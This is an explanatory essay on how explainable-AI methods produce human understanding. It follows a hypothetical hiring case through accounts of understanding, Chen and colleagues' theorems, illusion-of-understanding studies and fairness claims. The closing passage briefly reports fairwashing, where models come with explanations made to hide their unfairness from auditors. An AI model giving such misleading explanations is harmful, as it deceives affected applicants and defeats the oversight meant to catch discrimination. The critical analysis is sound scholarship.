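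To tell whether April should have come tenth, the manager needs *assessing*, the ability to judge accurately when an output or some other aspect of a system is inadequate, unreasonable or too likely to be so. General knowledge is sometimes enough. Anyone can see that an image classifier is wrong when it labels a person a gorilla. Judging whether the system ranked April lower because of her sex is harder, and she may need information about how it reached its decision. People who can assess an output are in a position to demand a further explanation, stop using the system or take the company to court.

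*Predicting* is the ability to anticipate, at least roughly, what the system will do with a given input. It depends more on experience with the particular system than recognizing an absurd ranking does, and a manager who can do the latter may still not have seen the ranking coming. In Speith and colleagues' example, April goes to a careers consultant who has seen many applications to this company. He expects the system to rank her well and encourages her to apply.

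The consultant could have learned this just by watching which applications succeed. *Intervening* usually takes more than observation, because it means working backwards from a desired result to the change that would produce it. Suppose he has noticed that people with long résumés get interviews. His predictions are good because people with many years of experience tend to have long résumés. But if he tells April to add two pages, her score will stay at 2.4, since the formula has no input for length. To help her, he has to know which variable changes her score. April intervenes on the system's input when she gains a qualification that raises her score and updates her application. A developer can also intervene on the processing, for example by changing the weight on employment gaps.

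*Explaining* means giving the causes of an outcome, or describing how something works in terms of its parts and their interactions. If the hiring system is a decision tree, a person can partly explain a rejection by pointing to an influential feature such as education. A complete explanation would describe the tree's nodes and how they are arranged and interact to produce the result. Explaining and intervening both require some knowledge of the system's inputs or workings, but a person may be able to do only one of them. A developer might know which setting to change but be unable to explain why, while Sam, the auditor, might be able to describe the tree but not know how to edit it. Speith and colleagues therefore put explaining and intervening on the same level.

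The last cluster is *designing*, which means being able to specify which components a system needs, how to organise them and how they will meet requirements such as accuracy and fairness. The developer might do this by constructing meaningful input features one at a time and checking the results. Training a neural network doesn't qualify, because the developer never specifies how the network works. A team could therefore have built the hiring system without understanding it in this sense. Designing is more demanding than explaining because a partial design has limited value, unlike a partial explanation, which is often useful. But an explanation that covered every component and interaction would essentially be a design.

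### Why the order is only a tendency

Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top. They say explicitly that someone can reach a higher level without having reached the ones below. A developer who knows nothing about nursing may be able to explain every node of the tree but unable to assess whether it treats nurses' career breaks reasonably. Difficulty also varies within a cluster. Within assessing, for example, finding out whether one decision relied on an applicant's sex may be easier than finding out whether the system is fair overall.

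Educational psychologists have the same trouble with Bloom's taxonomy. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) notes that whether creating something new is a high-level achievement depends on what is created, since writing a new sentence and writing a new scientific article would both count as creating something new.

Speith and colleagues hold that, other things being equal, a person who has one of these abilities to a higher degree also has more understanding. We can use this to compare two people on the same ability, but not to decide whether the developer who can explain the tree understands it better than the recruiter who can tell when its verdicts are unreasonable, and it may be a mistake to ask. Speith and colleagues advise against always aiming for the top of the pyramid. An explanation should support whichever ability the person needs,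 and at a given moment the manager may only need to read the ranking correctly.

### Can a person have one without the other?

A person might understand a system without being able to explain it or intervene on it. Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), objects to ability-based accounts of interpretability because abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than interpretability itself. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe interpretability very roughly as the degree to which people understand machine-learning algorithms, so her objection also applies to ability-based accounts of understanding. Wilkenfeld supports the objection by pointing out that circumstances can keep a mental state from showing in behaviour. Explaining takes language, and intervening takes at least some physical capacity. A developer of a hiring system who loses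 her speech after a stroke can no longer explain the system aloud, but it would be odd to conclude that she has stopped understanding it.

Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not fully capture the concept of understanding, but they argue that in XAI the ability is often what matters. For example, if the company owes April its reasons, a manager who understands the decision but can't explain it can't help her.

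This answer is good for deciding whether April has received what she needs, but less good for deciding what to do when she hasn't. If the manager fails because he doesn't understand the system, a better explanation might help him. If he fails because he can't express himself, a better explanation won't help, and the company should have someone else write to April. He would fail a test of explaining in either case, so the company would have to test other abilities to find the cause.

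Conversely, someone could show the abilities without the understanding. The manager might repeat an explanation word for word, or simply pass on answers from a reliable explanation tool. The ability to predict outputs is easy to fake when there are few possible ones. If the company invites one applicant in ten, a person who always predicts "rejected" will be right 90% of the time.

Speith and colleagues reply that parroting isn't really explaining and lucky guessing isn't really predicting, so people who do these things lack the abilities. They suggest testing for the abilities by asking people to reformulate the explanation or predict the outcomes of a range of counterfactual cases. The person who always answers "rejected" would be right only half the time on pairs of applicants who differ only in a gap, if one of each pair gets an interview. Speith and colleagues also rule out self-reports,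 because people can feel they understand something without being able to use it. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people systematically overestimated how well they understood everyday objects. The risk is greater when the company providing the explanation has an interest in making April feel satisfied.

If a manager is parroting but says the same words as someone who understands, the difference must lie either in his head or in how he would perform on other questions. Speith and colleagues look for it in his performance on other questions. However many he answers, a philosopher with a demanding account of understanding can say that the tests only indicate understanding, and Speith and colleagues concede that tests of ability may be fallible proxies for understanding in that sense.

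The two sides are fairly close in practice. *Why We Care About Understanding* defines understanding as a mental model but recommends much the same evidence, because people find it difficult to explain, predict, handle counterfactuals and succeed on hard cases consistently without one. Researchers on either side could therefore run the same experiment and disagree only about whether good performance on it is understanding itself or evidence of understanding.

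### Knowing that and knowing how

Buschmeier and colleagues divide understanding into *comprehension*, which is knowing that something is the case, and *enabledness*, which is knowing how to do or decide something. Each ranges from shallow to deep.

One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a verse as long as a counter is above zero and lowering the counter by one each time. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and repeats the verse while the condition holds. With deep comprehension, she also sees that each repetition changes the number the condition depends on, and perhaps that the program will print "1 bottles" near the end. Shallow enabledness lets her change the program to start at 77, while deep enabledness lets her rearrange it to fix the grammar.

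Comprehension and enabledness can develop unevenly. Native English speakers use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly without being able to state the rule, so they have deep enabledness but shallow comprehension. A person who has read a great deal about hand spinning but has never learned how fast to draw out the fibre has deep comprehension but shallow enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues call it *agency* when both are deep and people can use what they know flexibly to reach their own goals.

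They apply this to a bank customer whose loan application an automated system has rejected. She knows how to read counterfactual explanations but not how banks decide on loans. Filling in the form gives her a first hint of what matters. By asking what would have happened with a different income or loan term, she learns that the inputs are not necessarily independent, and that small changes to several of them may work better than a large change to one. With more experimenting, she can predict the decision and see which loans she could get. The case is imagined and doesn't show that real customers learn this way, but it does distinguish knowing how the company decides from having a way to get an interview, both of which April might gain from the same counterfactuals.

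Buschmeier and colleagues doubt that the extremes occur in complex tasks. They think that doing something in new situations deepens comprehension, and that comprehension makes people more capable. They acknowledge that comprehension can be observed only through abilities, so the two are hard to measure separately. They suggest giving people a task and then asking them to explain what they did. Someone who succeeds but can't explain it probably has shallower comprehension.

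Even that inference can fail. Buschmeier and colleagues cite research by Susan Goldin-Meadow on learners who could neither solve certain mathematical problems nor explain their attempts, but whose hand gestures contained information relevant to the correct solution. These learners were more likely to benefit from further explanation. They seem to have understood something before they had the abilities a written test would measure, which supports Krishnan's position. It also suggests that Speith and colleagues could accommodate some such cases by testing a wider range of behaviour.

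### Skills and credit

Stuart thinks that having an ability is not enough for understanding. He writes about how scientists use AI rather than about explanations of AI systems, but his argument applies to any ability-based account of understanding. A person with perfect eyesight can see more than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but doesn't understand more as a result. A radiologist who can find a tumour in an X-ray does understand something that others don't. According to Stuart, the difference is that the radiologist has a *skill*. She learned it through deliberate practice, it is specific to a task, and she has some control over how she uses it.

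He defines a person as having *pragmatic understanding* of a system if and only if they have the skills to manipulate the system or its parts robustly and successfully to achieve their goals, and they deserve credit for having gained those skills. A stricter, internalist version also requires the person to recognise that they have the skills. A talented climate modeller who believes she is bad at her work would have pragmatic understanding only on the looser version.

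The philosopher John Bengson holds that pragmatic understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method, which shows in skilled action. Stuart objects that people often master a method before anyone has spelled it out. He cites Poliseli's four-year study of ecologists, which found that the scientists often developed the relevant skills before making the corresponding methods explicit. Stuart adds that grasping may itself be an ability, in which case Bengson's account would be an ability-based account, the kind Bengson opposes.

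The requirement that skills be robust is useful for XAI, since it excludes lucky guessers and people who can handle only the cases they have rehearsed. The requirement of credit is harder to apply, because designers of explanations try to save people effort. If April receives a counterfactual so clear that she knows at once how to get an interview, she has done nothing that deserves credit. Stuart allows for a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding where a task is very easy, such as learning a new traffic sign. He considers it of little interest to philosophers of science, though it would be the best possible result for a company that writes to thousands of applicants.

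### One person, several verdicts

The careers consultant predicts the system's decisions very well, but he doesn't realize that he relies on the length of the résumé, and says he just has a feeling for these things. For Speith and colleagues, he understands the system in the sense that he can predict its decisions, but he can't explain them or help April change one. Buschmeier and colleagues would say he has some enabledness but little comprehension, by which they mean explicit knowledge. A philosopher who equates understanding with grasping a correct explanation would say that he doesn't understand why anyone gets an interview. Stuart would ask whether his predictions stay accurate when conditions change. If they become unreliable once all applicants start padding their résumés, his skill was not very robust. If they stay accurate but he attributes his success to luck, he fails the internalist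 version of Stuart's account.

The accounts disagree even more about a manager who keeps an explanation tool open all day. He knows what to ask it, notices when an answer doesn't fit the case, and gives applicants sound reasons, but without the tool he could say almost nothing about how the system works. If understanding is a mental model of the system, he has very little. Speith and colleagues would ask whether he can rephrase the tool's answers and extend them to new cases, or is only passing them on. For Buschmeier and colleagues, flexible use of outside help is part of what makes enabledness deep, although they think it is limited without comprehension. Stuart would credit the manager with the most understanding, because he holds that people who learn to use a tool well gain pragmatic understanding of both the tool and whatever they can successfully manipulate with it.

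Which verdict matters depends on what the company relies on the manager to do. If his job is to send April accurate reasons, the tool and the manager together may be good enough. If his job is to notice when the tool is wrong, he needs some knowledge of the hiring system that doesn't come from the tool.

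## When information produces understanding

What people learn from even an accurate explanation depends on what they already know. Suppose April reads that her employment gap lowered her score by 2 points. If she knows that women take more career breaks than men, she may suspect that the gap is a proxy for her sex. A reader who doesn't know this has no reason to suspect it.

People also need to know what the words in an explanation refer to. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a loan applicant who is told that his "income" and "character" were too low. He knows what income is, but "character" could mean almost anything. The researchers developed two questionnaires with a sample of 1,440 participants, one for numerical inputs and one for categorical ones. The questions cover whether people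 know what an input means, how it is measured and why a system would use it. Developers could then favour the inputs that a particular group finds easiest to understand. The questionnaires record only how well people think they understand an input, so someone who confidently misread "character" would also give it a high score.

### The task, the model and its errors

April may know what "employment gap" means and still be unable to tell whether it was a good reason to reject her. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal account of what else a person needs. It reviews 32 experiments on explanations and finds that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned at least one of three things: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the two differ. It defines each as a function of an input *X*, which here is an application.

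| Function | What it returns | April's case, if she would have done the job well |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, the task | The correct answer | Invite |
| *g*, the model | The model's answer | Reject |
| *z*, the model's error | 1 if the answers differ, otherwise 0 | 1 |

In symbols, *z* is:

$$z(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(X) \neq g(X) \\ 0 & \text{if } f(X) = g(X) \end{cases}$$

All three functions exist whether or not anybody understands them. A person has an approximation of each, written $f^H$, $g^H$ and $z^H$, and the closer an approximation is to its function, the better the person understands that function. Researchers can measure $g^H$ by asking the manager what the system will do with an application, and $z^H$ by checking whether he overrules the system in the right cases. Of the six abilities that Speith and colleagues describe, predicting therefore depends mostly on *g*, and assessing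 an output depends mostly on *z*.

Different people need different functions. The manager mainly wants to know *f*, since his job is to find good employees. April may care more about *g* and especially *z*, because an error would give her grounds for an appeal. A developer looks for errors to change *g*, while Sam, the auditor, checks whether the model and its errors comply with the law.

Chen and colleagues use *H* for *task-specific intuitions*, meaning whatever a person already knows or believes about the task. In diagnosing prostate cancer, *H* might include where the prostate is and what a dark area on the scan suggests. It excludes general abilities such as telling colours apart. These intuitions can be wrong. For example, a manager may be convinced that people with career breaks are unreliable, and this belief will affect how he reads April's explanation.

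What a person can work out also depends on what they are shown. Chen and colleagues draw a causal diagram of the correct answer in one case (*Y*), the model's prediction (*Ŷ*), whether that prediction is wrong (*Z*), and the person's belief about each, marked with a superscript *H*. They introduce an operator called *show*. Applying show(*Ŷ*) sets $\hat{Y}^H = \hat{Y}$ and removes every other influence on that belief. The manager no longer has to guess what the system decided about April, because the decision is on his screen. Unlike the standard *do* operator of causal statistics, *show* can add new arrows to the diagram.

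Even then, the diagram doesn't settle which way some arrows point. The manager may conclude that April is a good candidate because he has spotted an error in the system's reasoning, or he may already think she is good and infer that the system is wrong. Either way he would overrule the rejection, so an experimenter who sees only that he did can't conclude that a better grasp of the system's errors improved his decision.

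### Why an explanation of the model says little about the truth

Chen and colleagues describe a spectrum of tasks with *emulation* at one end and *discovery* at the other. In an emulation task, such as sorting news articles by topic, the model imitates human judgement and the person already knows the correct answers. In a discovery task, such as predicting who will do well in a job, the person doesn't know the correct answers.

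Their main result concerns an explanation *E* that a method computes from *g* alone. Most common methods, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, work this way.

1. Suppose the manager hasn't seen the prediction for April. His guess about it depends on her application and his own intuitions, neither of which contains information about *g*.
2. *E* does contain information about *g*, so it can bring his guess closer to the model's answer. If he learns that gaps cost 2 points, he can expect a low score. This is the first theorem.
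3. Now suppose he sees the prediction. He knows the model's answer for this case, and what remains unknown is whether the answer is correct.
4. With only two possible answers, *Y* and *Z* amount to the same question. If the system rejected April and was wrong, the correct answer was to invite her.
5. Everything in *E* came from *g*. Chen and colleagues assume that *g* has already given the best prediction it can, so it has no further information that would improve the prediction. Given the application and the model, *E* is therefore independent of the correct answer:

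$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g)$$

6. The manager's intuitions could still connect *E* with the truth. If we assume nothing about them, there is no such connection, and *E* can't improve his grasp of *f* or *z* beyond what he gained from seeing the prediction. This is the second theorem.

A person with no intuitions about a discovery task can therefore do no better than follow the model. This also makes *complementary performance*, where a person and a model together do better than either alone, impossible in such tasks without some assumption about *H*. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who can't read human language but has to sort articles by topic. The alien can learn from an explanation that highlights "basketball" that the model associates this string of symbols with sports. But it can't tell whether the association is correct, because it doesn't know what basketball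 or sports are.

In emulation tasks, the second theorem holds for a simpler reason. A person who knows the correct topic and sees the model's answer can compare the two without any explanation. An explanation can still help them with future cases. For example, learning that the wolf classifier relied on snow helps a developer foresee its errors, but only because the developer already knows that snow isn't part of a wolf.

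The theorems concern single cases that are independent of the training data. They also describe an upper limit, because they assume that people rationally use any information they have. Under the first theorem, an explanation *can* improve someone's grasp of the model, but most people could still learn nothing from it.

The assumption in step 5 is stronger than it looks. Suppose the model also outputs accurate confidence figures. A manager who knows nothing about recruitment would still do best to follow every prediction, since the model's answer is always the more likely one. But he could tell that a prediction with 51% confidence was more likely to be wrong than one with 99%, and send it to a colleague for review. He would then have learned something about *z* from information computed from *g*, so the theorem is safest as a claim about yes-or-no judgements.

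Chen and colleagues also say they have proved that explanations can't be effective without human intuitions. Their theorems support this only for explanations meant to improve people's understanding of the task or the model's errors. A developer who just wants to know how the system behaves may not need to know anything about recruitment.

### What two reviewers can learn from the same explanation

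Suppose Ruth and Owen each review the same 100 applicants that an AI system rejected for a job in warehouse planning. For 30 of them, the main reason the system gives is that they have no certificate in a certain software package. Ruth knows that the company has stopped using the package, but Owen doesn't. The system is wrong about 18 of these 30 applicants and 7 of the other 70, but neither reviewer knows this.

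Both reviewers learn the same thing about *g*, that the system uses the certificate. Owen has no reason to treat the 30 rejections differently, so he accepts all 100 and is right 75 times. Ruth overturns the 30 and accepts the rest, and is right 18 + 63 = 81 times. She needed the explanations to find out which rejections depended on the certificate, and her own knowledge to see that this made them suspect.

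Suppose Ruth is mistaken about the certificate. The company's new software works much like the old software, people with the certificate learn it faster, and the system is wrong in only 3 of the 30 cases. If she overturns all 30 anyway, she will be right 3 + 63 = 66 times, while Owen will be right 90 times. The explanations are as accurate as before, but they have made her decisions worse.

Chen and colleagues call Ruth's kind of knowledge an intuition about *relevance*. People can also have intuitions about *mechanism*, or how an input relates to the answer. For example, someone who believes education makes people less likely to reoffend will doubt a model that predicts reoffending because the defendant is well educated.

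The best example from Chen and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a good intuition from a bad one. A model that detects fake hotel reviews treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. They first use this as a case where people can see that a feature is irrelevant and should suspect an error. They then explain that the word is informative because crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews in this dataset about hotels in Chicago, and people tend to give fewer specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood, when they invent a visit. A reader who dismissed the word would sometimes overrule the model when it was right. Working out why the word matters would teach the reader something new about fake reviews, which Chen and colleagues call *expanding* a person's intuitions, as opposed to activating the ones they have.

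They suggest that designers also put information about *f* and *z* into explanations, for instance by reporting how often the model is right when it relies on "Chicago". If Owen's screen showed that rejections based on the certificate were wrong 60% of the time, he could overturn them and do as well as Ruth without knowing anything about the software. But a company doesn't normally find out how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it may have no such figure to report.

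### An experiment with age and education

Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuitions in an experiment with 242 adults in the United States. Participants read eight short profiles and said whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw an AI system's prediction and the feature it had supposedly relied on. The researchers had made up the predictions and explanations (a *Wizard-of-Oz* design) so that they could control whether these matched people's intuitions.

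Half of the profiles described people in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, and half people in their late forties who had only finished middle school. Of the 136 participants who saw the features' real names, 70 had the intuitions the researchers expected: income rises with age and education, and education matters more. These 70 would expect the young graduates to earn more than $50,000 and the older people to earn less than that. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI.

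| AI's prediction | Feature highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | Education | 90.71% |
| As expected | Age | 83.57% |
| Opposite | Age | 25.00% |
| Opposite | Education | 22.14% |

The large drop in the lower half of the table is poor evidence about explanations because, as Chen and colleagues point out, people who ignored the explanations would also have disagreed with predictions that contradicted their own. The top two rows are more informative because the predictions are the same and only the explanation differs. Agreement was 7 percentage points higher when the explanation named the feature people thought more important (p = 0.017). With 70 people giving two answers each, that is 127 of 140 answers compared with 117.

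The other 106 participants saw the same profiles with the features renamed "A" and "B", which was meant to remove their intuitions. Chen and colleagues expected this group to follow the AI more often, and report that it agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for people who saw the real names. But the breakdown by profile in the paper's appendix gives agreement rates of only 39% to 49% for the same group, averaging about 45%. The two figures can't both be right, and if the lower one is correct, the group followed the AI less often than people who saw the real names.

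Even the higher figure would be hard to interpret. People who saw the real feature names agreed with the AI only about half the time, largely because half of the predictions were designed to look wrong. If all the predictions had been plausible, this group might well have agreed more often than the group that saw renamed features.

The experiment modestly supports the idea that people judge a prediction partly by whether the explanation fits what they already believe. It measured agreement, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not directly test their theorems. Someone who agrees more readily when an explanation sounds right will catch more errors if their beliefs are correct, and fewer if the model shares their misconceptions.

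### The illusion of understanding

People who lack the knowledge to interpret an explanation often don't notice. Rozenblit and Keil found that participants overestimated how well they understood everyday objects, and called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how their participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. In different versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures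 such as cooking pasta.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A manager who can easily sort and filter the rankings might conclude that he understands how the system produces them.

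In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of AI systems create the same illusion. They had reason to expect it, because people may turn a few explanations of single decisions into a general rule that other decisions don't follow, and people who can name a system's inputs may think they know how it combines them. The manager who expected the network to deduct 2 points for a gap even from very experienced applicants may have made both mistakes.

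The study's participants played private lenders on a fictional website. Each saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would default. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that takes a majority vote among decision trees, in this case 100. Coloured cells showed how much each input had contributed to the prediction according to SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The researchers observed 40 people in supervised sessions and repeated the study online with 107 crowd workers. People felt they understood less once someone examined their understanding, and the researchers concluded that non-technical users do fall for the illusion of understanding more than they do.

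Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap*, says that even machine-learning experts have trouble interpreting such explanations when they get only a chart, though adding text to visual cues can help. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) found problems with text explanations too, in a study of a system that answers questions about images and gives its reasons in ordinary language. The researchers manipulated some of the system's inputs to see whether the explanations would help people diagnose its limitations. Participants had difficulty using the explanations to build an accurate mental model of the system, even in what the researchers considered a simple case.

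*Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that researchers usually attribute such misreadings to cognitive biases and other limits of the user, but its title calls the explanations themselves "leaky". In its study, participants tried to extract information from three explanations of individual predictions, including some that the explanations could not support. This is a useful way to test understanding, because a person who has understood April's bar chart should know which questions it leaves open.

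Experiments on the illusion usually measure it by how far people's ratings of their own understanding fall, and this fall can be hard to interpret. People who try to explain a zipper may discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers, which is the standard account, or they may become more modest about their understanding in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) supports the second explanation, because it reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If that explanation is right, a lower rating from the manager after a hard test would not show that he had found the particular gap in his knowledge that could lead him to reject a good applicant.

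People can also underestimate what they have learned. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after receiving explanations, yet said in conversation that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they applied a stricter standard the second time. The study also cites earlier work in which detailed explanations of how a system works raised people's measured understanding but lowered their own ratings of how well they understood. A company that chose between two explanations by asking applicants how well they understood each one could therefore reject the one that taught them more.

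### Text, conversation and interaction

The way information is presented may affect whether it informs or confuses people. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) examined this in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* by explaining a system to 30 people in Austria. The Austrian employment agency had planned to use the system to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. It compared each job-seeker with a standard group of young men with secondary education and rated the job-seeker's chances as high, medium or low. An employee would then confirm or correct the result.

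All participants saw a flowchart that followed a fictional job-seeker, Hannah, through this process. Ten read comments beside the chart, ten heard a researcher explain it and could ask questions throughout, and ten used a simple web page where they clicked buttons to reveal the text. Everyone then estimated some job-seekers' chances, explained how the algorithm would handle a new case, and said why it had ranked a woman with caring duties below an otherwise similar man without them.

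Schmude and colleagues analysed the answers using a framework from education research in which understanding something means being able to explain, interpret and apply it, view it critically, empathise, and reflect on one's own thinking. No participant showed all six abilities, but several combined up to four in a single answer. The form of the explanation had a limited effect overall. People who read the text explanation had more trouble than the other groups, and one of them, a car mechanic, said he learned better when he could ask questions. Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred text. People who had the conversation spoke more, and they interpreted, empathised and reflected more.

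These results are a weak basis for preferring conversation, because the groups differed in other ways. The average age was about 50 in the conversation group and 33 or 34 in the other groups, based on the ages listed in the paper. The conversation group also included three job-seekers and three employment-service workers, while the readers included no job-seekers and one social worker. Schmude and colleagues found that job-seekers tended to respond with empathy, so the conversation group may have given more of these responses because of who was in it. People who talk more also have more chances to say something that researchers will count as understanding.

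The trouble with text may partly be memory, since participants couldn't reread the explanation while they did the tasks, as April could with hers. Schmude and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which participants disliked written explanations but performed better with them, so asking people which form they like is a poor way to choose one.

### Understanding as a joint achievement

Some researchers see explaining as something a person and a system do together, rather than something the system delivers for the person to interpret. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) refers to work that takes this cooperative view. In a good conversation, the explainer watches for signs of confusion, helps the other person do slightly more than they could manage alone, and withdraws that help once they no longer need it. The other person guides the explanation by asking questions,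 objecting or looking puzzled.

Suppose April calls the company, and a recruiter tells her that her employment gap lowered her score. April says this makes no sense, because she spent the time on a training course. The recruiter realises she thinks the system was given the reason for the gap, when the input is only a 1 or a 0. He explains this, and April asks whether she could have entered the course as work experience. At the start, April didn't know enough to ask that question, and the recruiter couldn't have anticipated it because he didn't know what she had misunderstood. A better bar chart would probably not have led them to the question.

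In Chen and colleagues' terms, the conversation revealed a false belief in April's *H*, which the recruiter could then correct. It also gave her information that doesn't come from *g*, since the recruiter knows things about the job and the application form that no one could compute from the model. The second theorem doesn't apply to an explanation with these additions. It would still apply to a chatbot that only put LIME's output into friendlier words, however many questions April asked.

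Conversation may help people understand partly because it makes them explain things themselves. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* cites educational research which found that explaining something to oneself or to another person can be an important way of learning. If this is the main reason conversation helps, the company wouldn't need a recruiter on the phone. It could ask April to write down what she thinks would have changed the decision, and then show her whether she was right. She might also discover that she understood less than she thought.

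Conversation can strengthen the illusion too. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* warns that what makes an explanation persuasive can also convince people to trust a system without good reason, and that more explanation may simply make the system seem more trustworthy. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier. A patient, fluent assistant that answers all of April's questions could leave her very confident but no better able to judge her rejection.

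*Explanation Navigator* proposes using conversation to address this problem by guiding people away from conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. To do this, the system has to find out what April has concluded, and "I see, thank you" is poor evidence of that. Asking her to predict the result for an applicant with a gap and twelve years of experience would reveal more. If she subtracts 2 points, her answer shows what the system needs to explain next.

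## How understanding helps to satisfy a goal

Even if April comes to understand exactly why the company rejected her, she still has no interview. The value of her understanding depends on her goal. It is enough if she only wanted to know whether the decision was fair, but if she wanted a fair decision, somebody at the company still has to make one.

### Being fair and being known to be fair

Langer and colleagues built this difference into their model. A system satisfies a desideratum *substantially* if it, or the arrangement of people and rules around it, has the desired property. A stakeholder has *epistemic* satisfaction if she can tell whether that property is present. April can therefore have epistemic satisfaction about fairness by finding out that the system is unfair.

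| | April can know whether it is fair | April can't know |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is fair** | She has good reason to accept the rejection | She may suspect discrimination that never happened |
| **The system is unfair** | She has grounds for a complaint | She may apply again and lose for the same reason |

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) uses the two words a little differently, to describe people's purposes in using explanations. There, an epistemic goal is to observe how fair a model is, and a substantial goal is to change how fair it is. The two versions differ when a system was fair from the start. Such a system already treats April fairly, as she wants, without anybody having to change it. Langer and colleagues' version fits her case better, since she cares whether the system is fair and not whether an explanation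 made it so.

Understanding can *reveal* whether a goal is met, as when Sam, the auditor, discovers that the system disadvantages women. It can also *help to bring the goal about*, as when a developer uses what she knows about the model to repair it. For some goals, understanding is *part of meeting the goal*, and human oversight is the clearest example. If the company promises that a manager oversees the rankings, but he can't tell when a ranking is wrong, then he is only approving them, and improving the model wouldn't change that. Fairness doesn't require understanding in this way, because a fair system stays fair even if everyone forgets how it works.

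If an explanation fails to help a developer understand a model, the developer might still make the model fairer by trying different settings and checking the results. But a manager can't oversee the model without understanding it, so the company would have to find a different overseer or use a simpler system. Even a manager who understands the model's rankings perfectly still needs the authority to overrule them and enough time to review them.

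### One decision, all decisions and a repair

April needs to assess a single decision and wants to know whether her sex led to the rejection, either directly or through a stand-in such as the employment gap. If she can judge this accurately, she can tell whether the system wronged her in this respect. That ability is enough for epistemic satisfaction, more or less by definition. A list of three attributions couldn't give her that ability, and it is uncertain whether any explanation can.

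Sam has to assess the system's decisions as a whole and predict whether they will stay fair. Suppose the company invites 40% of applicants without a gap and 10% of applicants with one, whatever their sex. This year, a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men have a gap, so the invitation rate is the same for both:

$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 34\%$$

Sam can establish this by counting, without knowing that the system considers gaps. Next year, the company advertises to parents returning to work, and half of the women who apply have a gap. The women's rate falls to 25%, while the men's stays at 34%. Sam could have foreseen the drop if he had known that the system deducts points for gaps. He did not need to understand how the system works to judge this year's decisions, but understanding it would have helped him predict next year's.

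After Sam's discovery, the women's rate stays at 25% until a developer changes the system with the company's permission. If applicants with and without gaps are otherwise alike, removing the deduction would bring both rates to 40%. But the company could also equalise the rates without understanding the model, for example by ranking women and men separately and inviting the same percentage of each, though this may raise legal or moral objections. Understanding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair system, and mainly helps people find a repair that doesn't cause new problems.

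### Which fairness benefits hold up

XAI researchers have often promised more than this. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles, which they found by searching the literature in 2022 and following citations, and sorted the claims into seven types. According to these claims, explanations:

- help to achieve fairness in general;
- let people report on formal fairness, meaning fairness by a mathematical criterion;
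- let people trace the sources of formal unfairness;
- let people reduce formal unfairness;
- inform people's own judgements of fairness;
- make people see a system as fairer;
- let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice.

The general claim fails in two ways. People can check a system against a fairness criterion without any explanation, as Sam's count shows. And a company could publish its whole formula, including the deduction for gaps, and many applicants would still call it unfair.

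The claim about reporting often relies on feature attributions. If an explanation attributes little or no influence to sex, some researchers conclude that the system satisfies *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Deck and colleagues reply that low importance doesn't guarantee parity, because other inputs can carry the same information, as the employment gap does. They call this *redundant encoding*. They add that parity doesn't require low importance, because groups may differ in the inputs that the system uses. For instance, if the company kept the deduction next year but restored equal rates by lowering the threshold for women, the system would satisfy demographic parity even though sex had a large influence on its decisions.

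*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) gives a more optimistic account, based partly on a study of models that predicted whether young offenders would commit further crimes. LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables, and the researchers could then apply methods for reducing bias and assess the results. This is useful, much like finding the snow in the wolf pictures. It shows that an explanation can alert developers to a suspicious input, but it doesn't show that a model is fair when its explanation reveals no such input. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), post hoc methods that have only black-box access to a model can't reliably certify its fairness. Sam's count also uses only inputs and outputs, but it measures the rates directly instead of inferring them from an imitation of the model.

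Companies can also exploit the gap between the explanation and the system. Deck and colleagues cite several demonstrations of *fairwashing*, in which an unfair model comes with explanations that make it look fair. In one, an attack by Dimanov and colleagues made sensitive features look less important while the model's outcomes became more unfair.

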